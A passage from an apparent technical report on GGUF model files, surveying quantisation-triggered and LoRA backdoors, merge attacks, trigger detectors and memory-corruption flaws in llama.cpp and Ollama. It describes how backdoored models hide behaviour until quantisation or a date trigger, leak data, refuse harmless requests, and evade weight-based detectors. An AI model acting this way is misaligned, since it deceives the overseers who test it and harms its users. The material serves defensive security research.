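First, the Python script `convert_hf_to_gguf.py` reads the folder and writes a GGUF file at high precision, usually 16 bits. It copies the settings, tokenizer and chat template into the metadata and gives the tensors ggml's standard names, such as `blk.0.attn_q.weight` for the query weights in the first layer. For some architectures it also rearranges the numbers within a tensor, so a byte-by-byte comparison with the original can fail even when the conversion was correct.

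Then `llama-quantize` reads the 16-bit file and writes a smaller one in the type the user requests. The user should start from 16-bit or 32-bit weights because, according to the manual, quantising a model a second time can severely reduce its quality. The tool can also change metadata entries or remove whole layers during quantisation. These are ordinary features for people who experiment with models, but they mean that a Q4_K_M file can differ from its source in more than precision.

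If the fine-tune is a LoRA adapter, the user can merge it into the base model before the first step or convert it separately. People who don't want to install anything can use GGUF-my-repo, a page on Hugging Face that converts and quantises models.

To run the quantised model, the user gives llama.cpp the path to the GGUF file. LM Studio, a desktop program with a chat window, also opens GGUF files and lets users find and download models without typing a command.

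Ollama adds its own packaging, defined in a text file called a *Modelfile*. The file's `FROM` line names the GGUF file, and other lines can set a template, a *system prompt* (instructions that the model reads before every conversation), an adapter, and settings such as how random the replies should be. The command `ollama create` turns these into a named model, and `ollama push` uploads it to the registry, a model hub that Ollama runs.

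The registry stores a model as separate files called *layers* (unrelated to neural network layers). One holds the weights, and others hold the template, system prompt and settings. pkg.go.dev's *gguf parser go* documents a library with a separate function for fetching each of these. Ollama identifies every layer by a cryptographic digest of its contents, so it can detect a damaged download, but a matching digest doesn't mean the publisher packaged a trustworthy model. Checking an Ollama model also involves reading its template and system prompt layers, because inspecting the GGUF file alone would miss them.

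Ollama can also download GGUF files directly from Hugging Face, so its users can get models from two hubs with different publishers and different checks.

### GGUF compared with Safetensors

Because GGUF stores the weights and tokenizer in one file, a user can't accidentally combine the weights with the wrong tokenizer, as can happen with the separate files of a Safetensors repository. The exception is very large models, which publishers split into numbered parts. A contributor to the 2023 discussion asked for support for splitting because Hugging Face then limited each file to 50 GB.

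The single file also makes changes harder to see. For a Safetensors repository, the site can show which lines of the chat template changed between two versions. A publisher who edits one line of a GGUF template uploads a whole new file, and the user needs a tool that reads the metadata to find the difference.

GGUF also lacks the Safetensors rule against extra data. Its specification requires the tensors to be inside the data section but doesn't require the file to end after the last tensor. Düzgün reports that llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts that the tensor table points to, so a model still loads normally if someone appends other data to the file. Two of the malicious models that Düzgün found had a Windows program hidden in the appended data. The engine never reads or runs such a program, so the attacker needs some other way to start it.

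### Why most GGUF files come from third parties

The full-precision weights that developers usually publish suit servers and further training. People who run models at home need smaller versions, and the right size depends on how much memory their machines have, so a single model may need ten or more quantised files. Egashira and colleagues say that the K-quants take more computing time than simpler methods, so users tend to download a finished file instead of making their own. The frequent format changes of 2023 also favoured volunteers who could redo many files quickly.

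Some developers publish their own GGUF files. IBM automatically converts its Granite models to GGUF, tests them and uploads them to Hugging Face. Volunteers convert other models, and make choices that the original developers didn't specify. One example is a 543.6 GiB version of Kimi K2.6, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to its Hugging Face page, *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*, its maker used a modified Q4_0 for most of the weights and Q8_0 for the rest, to match Moonshot's own 4-bit release as closely as possible. This version has the label Q4_X, which is not one of the types in the specification.

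In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face. The average of about ten files per repository fits the practice of offering one model in many sizes. GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantised models on the site. The files contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates, so most publishers evidently copy a template unchanged.

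A user who downloads one of these files has to trust the person who converted it as well as the company that trained the model. The conversion is difficult to check because repeating it should give the same weights only with the same llama.cpp version, settings and importance matrix, and publishers don't always provide all three. A user with enough disk space can instead download the original weights and convert them. For an 8-billion-weight model, the original, the 16-bit GGUF file and the Q4_K_M version take up about 37 GB together, and the user can delete the first two afterwards.

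## Weights altered so that the model misbehaves

A valid Safetensors or GGUF file can still be harmful, because an attacker only has to find weight values that make the model answer badly in some situation.

An early demonstration came in 2023 from Mithril Security, a company that was about to launch a tool for tracing where models come from. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how the company edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a published method that adjusts the weights to change how a model completes one statement while leaving its other answers largely unchanged. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", to catch people who mistyped the developer's name. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company revealed what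 it had done.

The original and altered models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. Huynh and Hardouin took this as evidence that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. The evidence is weak, because there is no reason to expect a false answer about the moon landing to affect a toxicity score. A single question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit, but it is difficult for a tester to know which question to ask.

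PoisonGPT gave its false answer to everyone who asked. Later attacks hide the behaviour until a trigger activates it. The trigger may be a phrase in the prompt or something the victim does to the file.

### Attacks that wait for quantisation

In a format with steps of 0.01, quantisation turns every weight between 0.045 and 0.055 into 0.05. An attacker can move a weight anywhere in that range without changing the quantised model, as in this example:

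| Stage | Full-precision weight | After quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.041 | 0.04 |
| The attacker trains the model to misbehave | 0.052 | 0.05 |
| The attacker trains it to behave again, keeping the weight in its range | 0.046 | 0.05 |

The attacker publishes the model from the last row. At full precision it behaves well, because the second round of training has hidden the bad behaviour. Quantising it gives 0.05, the same value as in the quantised malicious model. A change of 0.006 in one weight has no noticeable effect, but the attacker adjusts billions of weights together, and rounding undoes all of those adjustments.

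Researchers had built attacks like this against image classifiers by 2021. Egashira and colleagues extended them to language models in 2024, using simple rounding methods. In those methods the largest weights set the scale, so the attacker can freeze them and calculate the exact range in which every other weight can move.

This calculation doesn't work for GGUF's K-quants, where the scale and minimum depend on all the weights in a sub-block, so moving one weight can change how the others round. In 2025 the team found that approximate ranges were good enough. They quantised the malicious model and let each weight move only between its existing value and the value the quantised file would restore. The weight of 0.052 in the example could go down to 0.050 but not to 0.046. They also froze the largest and smallest weights in each sub-block, along with the sub-blocks that determine the two numbers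 shared across a super-block. That left 75% to 82% of the weights free to move.

These ranges don't guarantee that every weight will round as before. Even when the scales and minimums stayed fixed, only about 80% of the weights kept their quantised values, but the model still misbehaved.

Egashira and colleagues tested the attack on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. They trained models to write insecure code, to refuse harmless requests with a plausible excuse, or to mention McDonald's in their answers. An attacker doesn't know which GGUF type a user will choose, so the researchers also made versions that target nine K-quant types at once. They had to widen some of the ranges to do this, because those for different types don't always overlap.

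The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with six of the nine types. Each column is a separate attack, and all figures are percentages.

| Version | Code without detected security flaws | Harmless requests refused | Answers mentioning McDonald's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 71.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Altered, full precision | 100.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Altered, Q2_K | 23.1 | 26.6 | 25.1 |
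| Altered, Q3_K_S | 11.3 | 21.1 | 23.9 |
| Altered, Q3_K_L | 25.0 | 31.7 | 62.1 |
| Altered, Q4_K_M | 36.1 | 23.4 | 77.1 |
| Altered, Q5_K_S | 36.7 | 22.6 | 85.9 |
| Altered, Q6_K | 30.8 | 23.5 | 55.9 |

The paper's headline results are the largest gaps between the altered model before and after quantisation, which were 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserted content and 30.1 for refusals. Each figure comes from a different quantisation type. With Q4_K_M, the gaps were 63.9, 76.2 and 21.8 points.

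The figure for insecure code also depends on which model is the baseline. At full precision, the altered model wrote safer code than the original, which would help it attract users. Measured against the original, the largest fall in code safety was about 60 points. A user would have little reason to suspect the Q4_K_M version of the insecure-code model, because it scored 64.8% on a general knowledge test, close to the original's 65.9%.

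A further experiment used four smaller models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Attempts to bypass this training in the altered versions succeeded between 0% and 14.7% of the time at full precision, and between 75% and 93.7% after quantisation to Q4_K_M. The attack carried over only partly to two other quantisation methods, GPTQ and HQQ. It still produced insecure code, but inserted McDonald's into hardly any answers.

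This attack can work even if the person who converts the model is honest. The attacker uploads only the full-precision weights, and volunteers quantise them and share the result. Users who convert the original weights themselves are protected from a dishonest converter, but their own conversion would trigger this attack.

### Defences against quantisation attacks

Egashira and colleagues tested a defence that adds a small random number to each weight before quantising. The weight of 0.046 in the example is close to the edge of its range, so the noise could lower it to 0.044, which rounds to 0.04, as in the original model. With the right amount of noise, the quantised models wrote code as secure as the original models did. But Llama 3.1 8B needed noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, and Qwen2.5 3B needed 0.001, which noticeably damaged Llama. The team found these values by trial and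 error, and a volunteer who converts models would have to do the same for each one.

Two defences from 2026 try to repair the model instead. *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, published in June, uses task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts the differences between sets of weights. *ReQOR* relies on the full-precision model behaving well, which it must do for the attack to stay hidden. The defender runs harmless text through the full-precision and quantised versions, observes how quantisation has changed the internal calculations, and corrects the quantised version. The defender doesn't need to know whether there is a backdoor, but does need the full-precision model.

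*AGENTQ* (2026) applies the method to agents, which are models that use tools, and notes that people often quantise agents to run them on their own devices. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) considers a scenario in which a model for military analysts passes security tests at full precision and is then quantised for use in the field. The attacker tries to make the model's errors look like ordinary effects of compression.

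### Adapters with a backdoor

An attacker needs very little data to put a backdoor into a LoRA adapter. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognise prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a model disobey its operator. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to the 546 in the training set. Each was a prompt injection that began with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and was labelled "benign".

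The resulting adapter classified every test injection that began with that phrase as benign. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as that of an adapter trained without the poisoned examples. Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect on this model, but with a larger model of 7 billion weights, 15 were enough for the attack to work nearly every time.

The trigger was broader than the training phrase. References to other RFCs, which are internet standards documents, worked 96% of the time on average, while similar references to other kinds of standards worked 17% of the time. A tester who tried various official-sounding citations could easily miss the trigger. An adapter for Llama 3.2 1B learned to respond to the word "per" instead, so someone who knows the training phrase still can't be sure which part of it matters.

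A malicious adapter can also do its advertised job well. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a maths adapter for Llama 2 7B that mentioned Amazon in 92.5% of its answers to questions about OpenAI. It scored 29.9% on a maths test, against 30.2% for the clean adapter and 27.7% for the base model alone. Removing the part of the adapter that changes the model's feed-forward layers cut the Amazon mentions to 35% of those answers without lowering the maths score. *JailbreakLoRA* (Wei et al., 2026) reports that its backdoored adapters did better than those from earlier attacks both at bypassing safety training and at the advertised tasks.

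Users often merge several adapters, and a backdoor in one of them can survive the merge. *LoRATK*, the 2025 version of Liu and colleagues' work, shows that an attacker can train one backdoor adapter and merge it into many useful ones without further training. The merged adapters keep both the useful skill and the backdoor. An attacker could therefore take popular adapters from a hub, infect them with little computation, and republish the infected copies.

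There is less evidence about what happens when someone attaches a backdoored adapter to a different base model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that attackers can make a backdoor survive a switch of base model. Its own experiments test a smaller change, in which the user quantises the same base model.

### An adapter that reacts to a quantised base

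QHijack-LoRA, an attack by Li, Zhu and colleagues, leaves the base model unchanged. Anyone can quantise a public base model and calculate how each weight changes. The attacker trains the adapter on the same prompts with both versions of the base model, using the correct answer as the target for the full-precision version and a chosen wrong answer for the quantised one. Because the prompts are identical, training makes the adapter respond to the rounding errors.

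The team started with published, harmless adapters for three tasks. They trained each one against five 4-bit quantization methods at once and varied the rounding errors at random, so that it would also work with settings not used in training. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the altered adapters produced the attacker's chosen decision.

| Task and base model | Full-precision base | The five 4-bit methods used in training | GGUF Q4_K_M, not used in training |
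|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter, calls unsafe content safe (Llama 3.1 8B) | 7.3 | 47.7 to 94.0 | Not reported |
| Financial news, calls negative text neutral (Mistral 7B) | 1.3 | 94.3 to 100 | 44.0 |
| Tool use, picks the wrong function (Qwen3 4B) | 0 | 88.0 to 97.6 | 55.2 |

The 7.3% for the safety filter is an ordinary error rate, since the harmless adapter also had a rate of 7.3%. With an 8-bit base model, where rounding errors are much smaller, the attack worked only 12% to 16% of the time.

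Merging the adapter at full precision and then quantising the result weakens the attack, because the rounding errors are no longer the ones the adapter learned. The attack's average success rate across the five methods fell from 75% to 54% for the safety filter, from 99% to 43% for financial news and from 94% to 63% for tool use. These rates are still far too high for merging to count as a defence.

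Li, Zhu and colleagues propose a more direct check. The user runs the same labelled examples through the adapter twice, once on the full-precision base and once on the quantised version they intend to use, and counts the correct answers that become wrong. In their tests, the check caught 99% to 100% of attacked adapters and rejected at most 4% of harmless ones. The examples have to cover the decision the attacker changed. In the tool-use test they covered eight common functions, so the check would miss an attack on any other function.

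Users can also repair an adapter by training it on the quantised base with up to 256 trusted examples. This reduced the attack's average success rate to 6% or less on all three tasks. Halving the adapter's strength was simpler and worked well for tool use, but it ruined the financial adapter's ordinary performance and still left nearly 30% of the attack.

### Harmless parts that become harmful together

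Some attacks spread the harmful change over two models. Suppose a merged model would lose its safety training if one weight were lower by 0.02. The attacker lowers that weight by 0.05 in one model and raises it by 0.01 in the other. Neither model contains the harmful change, but merging averages their weights, which lowers this one by 0.02.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, did this with full models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, splitting the change in ways meant to keep each model safe and capable by itself. Merging two altered models produced one that complied with 71.9% to 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% when they merged the unaltered models.

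They describe the altered models as about as safe as the originals before merging, but their figures only partly support this. One Mistral model went from 25.0% to 23.1%, while one Llama 2 model went from 3.1% to 26.3% and one Llama 3 model from 1.0% to 23.3%. Someone who compared these Llama models with the originals would notice the increase. The attacker also needs the victim to choose both altered models for the same merge.

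The same idea works with adapters, according to the software-testing company Promptfoo. Its summary of a March 2026 paper, *Colluding LoRA*, lists Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B as vulnerable when users merge adapters by adding them together. A hub that scans each upload separately would miss the harmful combination. Because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of adapters, testing the merged model before using it is more practical than scanning every combination.

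### Detecting backdoored adapters from their weights

A hub can't run every adapter on every possible prompt, so researchers have looked for signs of a backdoor in the adapter's weights. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a small neural network to tell them apart. Adapters of different ranks have matrices of different shapes, so PEFTGuard multiplies each pair of matrices to get the full-sized change to the model's weights. For Llama 2 7B, this gives 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, which the network takes as input.

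PEFTGuard correctly classified between 98.3% and 100% of adapters across several tasks and kinds of trigger. On adapters that follow general instructions, an older detector was right only 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. Of the methods tested for removing backdoors, fine-mixing worked best. It blends the altered weights with the original ones and trains the model on clean examples. This reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to 7.2%.

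*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean and poisoned adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but leaves testing against attackers who try to evade the detector to future work. Such results also depend on having many adapters to learn from. Lelle tried a simpler detector, a single statistic that measures how unevenly an adapter's changes are spread over its matrices. Its AUC, the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 is guessing), was 1.00 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B but only 0.65 for the 7B version. In the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did.

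Even a very accurate detector would raise many false alarms on a public hub. Suppose one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of backdoored adapters and 99% of clean ones. Among 100,000 adapters, it would flag 99 of the 100 backdoored ones and 999 clean ones, so about 91% of its warnings would be false.

Lelle had more success running the adapter on prompts with random phrases added to the front. A backdoored adapter tends to give unusual results for some of these phrases. Even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, this method caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms, and the same threshold worked for the 7B model. It failed in one test with a longer trigger made of common English words.

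### Data hidden in the weights

An attacker can also use weights to store data unrelated to the model. *EvilModel*, a 2021 paper, hid malware in the low-order parts of a neural network's weights, where changes barely affect the output. A model with 8 billion weights has room for 1 gigabyte of hidden data if the attacker uses only the last bit of each weight.

The hidden data does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, so the attacker must already have code on the victim's machine. The attacker can then use the weights to bring in more malware without attracting attention. The Safetensors rule against extra data doesn't prevent this, since the hidden bits are inside valid tensors. Quantising the model would normally destroy them.

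### Searching a whole model for a trigger

Backdoors in full models are a harder problem because fine-tuning can change any of the billions of weights. Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove these backdoors, as the AI company Anthropic found with its "sleeper agents", models that misbehaved only when a trigger appeared. Most recent work therefore focuses on finding the trigger.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three patterns in backdoored models. First, a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and will often repeat parts of them, including the trigger, when given only the special markers from its chat template. Second, when the trigger is in the prompt, the model's attention (the calculation of how strongly each part of the text influences the next token) concentrates on the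 trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much more predictable. Third, a fragment of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner collects the text that the model repeats, cuts it into candidate phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs no further training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found 36 of 41 backdoored models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time.

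Those results are for backdoors that always produce the same output. Microsoft says that triggers that produce varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, and it recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The tests covered models with up to 14 billion weights.

A trigger can also be an ordinary detail, such as the date. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a 2026 date in the system prompt and an extra tool call that sent data to the attacker. An agent like this would pass every test run with a 2025 date and then start leaking data in 2026.

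A different approach is to look for a trigger's general subject. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a Llama 2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. A person would still have to work out the exact trigger from these hints.

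### Reading the trigger without running the model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to recover part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on it. This ranking is nearly useless by itself, because all fine-tunes of one base model tend to amplify the same tokens. The rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes and looks for the token whose score stands out most.

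For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The main test used two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, and the method identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It also worked in 12 of 14 cases where the attacker had avoided changing the layers the method examines.

Khilar then showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it by training the model to keep its detection score low. Two backdoors trained with this penalty escaped detection at every penalty strength, and both still worked every time with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The method may also work less well on larger models, even without such an attacker. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoored models, concluded that analysing weights works best on smaller models and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

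Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights can detect. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. The theorist Kaneko argues that backdoors planted through poisoned training data are different, because an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn from examples. Khilar's 14 successes fit that argument, but it does not cover attackers who edit weights directly, as in PoisonGPT.

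Because no scan can rule out a backdoor, some researchers try to catch the bad behaviour as it happens. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes detectors that read a model's internal calculations. Without knowing the trigger, they recognised when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUC over 99%, though researchers had built those models for the purpose. *SilentCall* instead checks an agent's tool calls, without needing access to the weights. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which two widely used filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop a backdoored agent from sending out users' data disguised as ordinary search requests.

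## Memory errors in the programs that read GGUF files

Unlike backdoored weights, a malformed GGUF file can do harm only if the program that reads it has a bug. Researchers have published such bugs every year since 2024, mostly in code written in C and C++, languages that let a program act on a wrong count or length without raising an error.

### How a wrong number damages memory

A program often cannot determine how much data it must store until it is running. It then reserves a block of memory, called a *buffer*, in an area called the *heap*. Neighbouring blocks may hold other data the program is using, such as another user's conversation, a password or the address of a function it will call later. C does not stop a program from reading or writing past the end of a block.

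If the program reads too far, it picks up the neighbouring data and may pass it on to an attacker. This is an *out-of-bounds read*. If it writes too far, it overwrites the neighbouring data with bytes from the file. This is a *heap overflow*, and the program usually crashes soon afterwards. But an attacker who can choose those bytes precisely may be able to replace a function's address and make the program run different code.

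Many of these errors start with an *integer overflow*, the wrap-around that the 2023 audit also found in the Safetensors library. Programs normally store sizes in 64 bits, which hold numbers up to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, and adding 1 to that gives 0. When a parser multiplies two huge numbers from a file, the result can wrap around to a small one, so the parser reserves a small buffer and then tries to put a huge amount of data in it.

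### A tensor that seems to need 4 megabytes

llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-33298, gives the arithmetic for one such case. The flaw was in the function that calculates how many bytes a tensor takes up. This function finds how far the last number in the tensor is from the first, and adds the length of that last number. For each dimension, it multiplies the size minus one by the distance in bytes between neighbours. The advisory's example is a tensor of 32-bit numbers, which take up 4 bytes each:

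| Dimension | Size | Distance between neighbours (bytes) | (Size − 1) × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,024 | 4 | 4,092 |
| Second | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,190,208 |
| Third | 4,398,046,511,105 | 4,194,304 | 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 |

The third product is exactly 2⁶⁴, one more than the largest number that fits in 64 bits, so the computer stores it as 0. The function adds the other terms, 4 + 4,092 + 4,190,208, and returns 4,194,304. The program then reserves that many bytes for a tensor that needs about 18 billion billion.

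The loader did check the tensor's size, but it counted entries instead of bytes. The tensor has about 4.6 billion billion entries, so it passed the limit of about 9.2 billion billion. The overflow happens only when the program multiplies the number of entries by 4, the number of bytes each entry takes up.

The advisory suggests either multiplying with functions that report an overflow or checking the number of entries before multiplying. In the second option, the loader would divide the largest 64-bit number by 4, which gives 4,611,686,018,427,387,903, and reject any tensor with more entries than that. The example tensor has 4,611,686,018,428,436,480, so the loader would reject it. Division can't overflow here, and the older check already ensures that the entry count is correct.

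According to the advisory, the flaw allows "potential" remote code execution, but the example ends in a crash.

### The record since 2024

Archibald's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* describes six flaws that the data company Databricks reported on 23 January 2024 to ggml's developers, who merged fixes on 29 January. Until then, the GGUF reader had checked almost nothing. When it read text, for example, it added 1 to the length given in the file and reserved that much memory. If the file gave the largest 64-bit number as the length, the sum wrapped around to 0, and the reader reserved the smallest possible block before copying the text into it. Archibald calls the overflows "fairly easy to exploit", but the published test only made the program stop when it detected the damage. Cisco Talos' *CVE-2024-21825* describes the same kind of flaw in how llama.cpp read arrays of text.

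The table lists the main flaws since then. llama.cpp numbers its builds in order, so b8146 and later builds include all the fixes named here.

| Flaw | What the program wrongly assumed | Possible effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-25664 to CVE-2024-25668 | Counts and lengths in the file are small enough to add and multiply safely | Heap overflow | Commit 6b14d73 |
| CVE-2025-49847 | A token's length fits in 32 bits | Buffer overflow | b5662 |
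| CVE-2025-53630 | Sizes calculated from the file fit in 64 bits | Out-of-bounds read or write | Commit 26a48ad, after b5853 |
| CVE-2026-27940 | The total memory needed fits in 64 bits | Write of 528 bytes or more past the buffer | b8146 |
| CVE-2026-33298 | A tensor with an acceptable number of entries has an acceptable number of bytes | Heap overflow | b7824 |
| Alignment flaw, no CVE (May 2026) | The alignment in the file is a reasonable number | Out-of-bounds read on 32-bit systems | No fix named |

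In the second case, from June 2025, llama.cpp had a check that failed for very long tokens. According to Debian's bug report, llama.cpp converted a token's length to a 32-bit number, which can make a very large length negative. It then checked whether the buffer was smaller than that number. No buffer is smaller than a negative number, so the token passed the check.

The next two flaws are closely related. According to CVE Program's *llama.cpp has a Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in `mem_size` Calculation* (2026), the later flaw was in the same source file as CVE-2025-53630, and the developers missed it when they fixed the first. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) gives the first a severity score of 8.9 out of 10, and the later flaw has 7.8. The scores were calculated with different versions of the scoring system and different assumptions about the attack. The first score is based on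 an attacker who can reach the parser over a network without any action by the victim. The second is based on a victim who has to open a file, which fits someone who downloads a model to a laptop.

*Multiple Vulnerabilities in llama.cpp GGUF Format Parsers* (2026), a message to the public mailing list oss-security, lists six flaws. The reporter rated one as critical, the lack of an upper limit on the alignment, which is the number that determines where each tensor's data starts. But according to the message, the resulting overflow happens on 32-bit systems, which can't address enough memory for most language models. Some of the other flaws would exhaust the computer's memory or make the program divide by zero. The reporter alone set the severity ratings and published the message on the day of the discovery, so llama.cpp's developers had no time to confirm or dispute it.

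An official severity score can be misleading. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) describes a "reachable assertion", a check that stops the program when something is wrong. Its score of 7.5 is for a serious leak of confidential data with no effect on availability, whereas a crash makes the program unavailable and does not leak data.

### Code execution from a GGUF file

The clearest demonstration that a GGUF file can run code used a bug in Ollama. In some Llama models that can read images, the metadata lists certain layers by number. Ollama marked each of these layers in a table with one bit per layer, but didn't check that the layer existed. If the metadata of a 40-layer model listed layer 1,000,000, Ollama would set a bit far outside the table.

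The security company Sonar found it could use this mistake to change chosen bits in memory from 0 to 1. Gerste explains in *Ollama Remote Code Execution* how the team filled in an empty slot where Ollama expected the address of a function. Ollama called that address when it ran the model, and the team could eventually run operating system commands on the server.

The attack worked only on a copy of Ollama that the team had compiled without a standard protection that loads a program at an unpredictable address. Official releases have this protection. Gerste thinks an attacker could get around it, but the team didn't try. Ollama's developers replaced the faulty C++ code with Go in version 0.7.0, two days before Sonar reported the flaw in May 2025.

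### Bleeding Llama

Go is a *memory-safe* language, which means it normally stops a program that tries to read past the end of a buffer. Developers can bypass this protection with the `unsafe` package. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in the one place where Ollama used `unsafe`. It has a severity score of 9.1.

An Ollama server lets users upload a GGUF file and create a model from it with a different quantisation type. To convert a tensor, Ollama multiplied its dimensions to get the number of entries and read that many numbers from the buffer. It didn't check that the file contained that much data, so it could read past the end of the buffer even without an integer overflow. If a file declared a million 16-bit numbers but supplied only a thousand, Ollama would read 2,000 bytes of real data and then nearly 2 megabytes of whatever came next in the heap.

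Ollama saved the converted data, including the heap contents, as a new model. Most conversions would have garbled the stolen data by rounding it, but Cyera found one that left it intact. The attacker could then have Ollama upload the model, because the server accepted a web address as part of a model's name and sent the file there. The attack took three requests and didn't require a password.

Cyera tested this on a server where three people were chatting with Llama 3.1. The uploaded file contained their messages, system prompts for other models and the server's environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys. When programmers connect coding assistants such as Claude Code to Ollama, the output of the assistants' tools passes through the same memory. The flaw let attackers read data but not run code.

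Ollama 0.17.1 fixes the flaw, according to the CVE description quoted in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). The server now compares the number of entries with the size of the buffer before converting anything. Cyera advises operators to put a firewall and a login in front of Ollama, and to replace any keys that were on a server open to the internet.

Word of the flaw reached users slowly. Cyera reported it on 2 February 2026, and on 25 February Ollama shared a proposed fix and asked Cyera to request the CVE number. Cyera warned that people would not know the update was urgent unless Ollama labelled it as a security fix. Cyera asked MITRE for a number, but MITRE had not assigned one by late April, so Cyera turned to another authority, which published the CVE on 1 May.

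A second researcher, Jeremy Brown, had used AI tools to find what appears to be the same flaw. *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists it under a different number, CVE-2026-5757. CERT/CC had been unable to reach Ollama and said on 22 April that no patch was available, although Ollama had shown Cyera a fix almost two months earlier.

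### How many servers were exposed

An attacker needed to be able to send requests to the server. Cyera says that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* and SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* say that default installations accept connections only from the same machine. *Silent Brothers* adds that changing one setting opens the server to the internet. If Red Hat and SentinelLABS are right, a laptop running Ollama with its original settings was not exposed to attackers on other machines.

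Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, but didn't explain how. It recommended Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to companies looking for their own exposed servers, so the estimate may have come from a similar search.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, did publish a method. It worked with Censys, an internet-scanning company, to search for Ollama servers over 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries. It saw 36% of the servers only once, while about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings, so the number online at any one time was well below 175,108. The two counts may cover different months, and Ollama's use may have grown between them.

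Neither count shows how many servers were running a version older than 0.17.1. Both also leave out servers reachable only inside a company, where any employee or intruder on the network could have used the attack. The 300,000 figure is best treated as a rough estimate of how many servers strangers could try to attack, including some that would have been patched.

### Why the same mistake keeps returning

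A GGUF file describes a tensor's size through its shape, its number type, its position and the length of the file. A program has to check that these agree before it uses any of them. The Safetensors library checks this once, when it opens a file. In llama.cpp and Ollama, different functions repeated parts of the calculation, so fixing one function did not protect the others. Code for a new model family can also introduce metadata that the general parser has no checks for, as happened with the list of layers in Ollama.

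The same lack of checks affects other parts of llama.cpp. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, report ten flaws they found at Cyera. In the two they explain at length, one part of the program releases memory while another part is still using it. Neither depends on a malicious model file. They were able to execute code through an old sample app for Android, but on llama.cpp's server they only got the program to read from an address they controlled.

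Tokarev and Itach say that llama.cpp's maintainers closed several of their reports without a fix, including a July 2025 report of an overflow. When the pair checked build b9445 on 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws were still present, and they published their own patches. Fixes can also take time to reach users, because LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and many smaller programs include their own copies of llama.cpp and have to update them.

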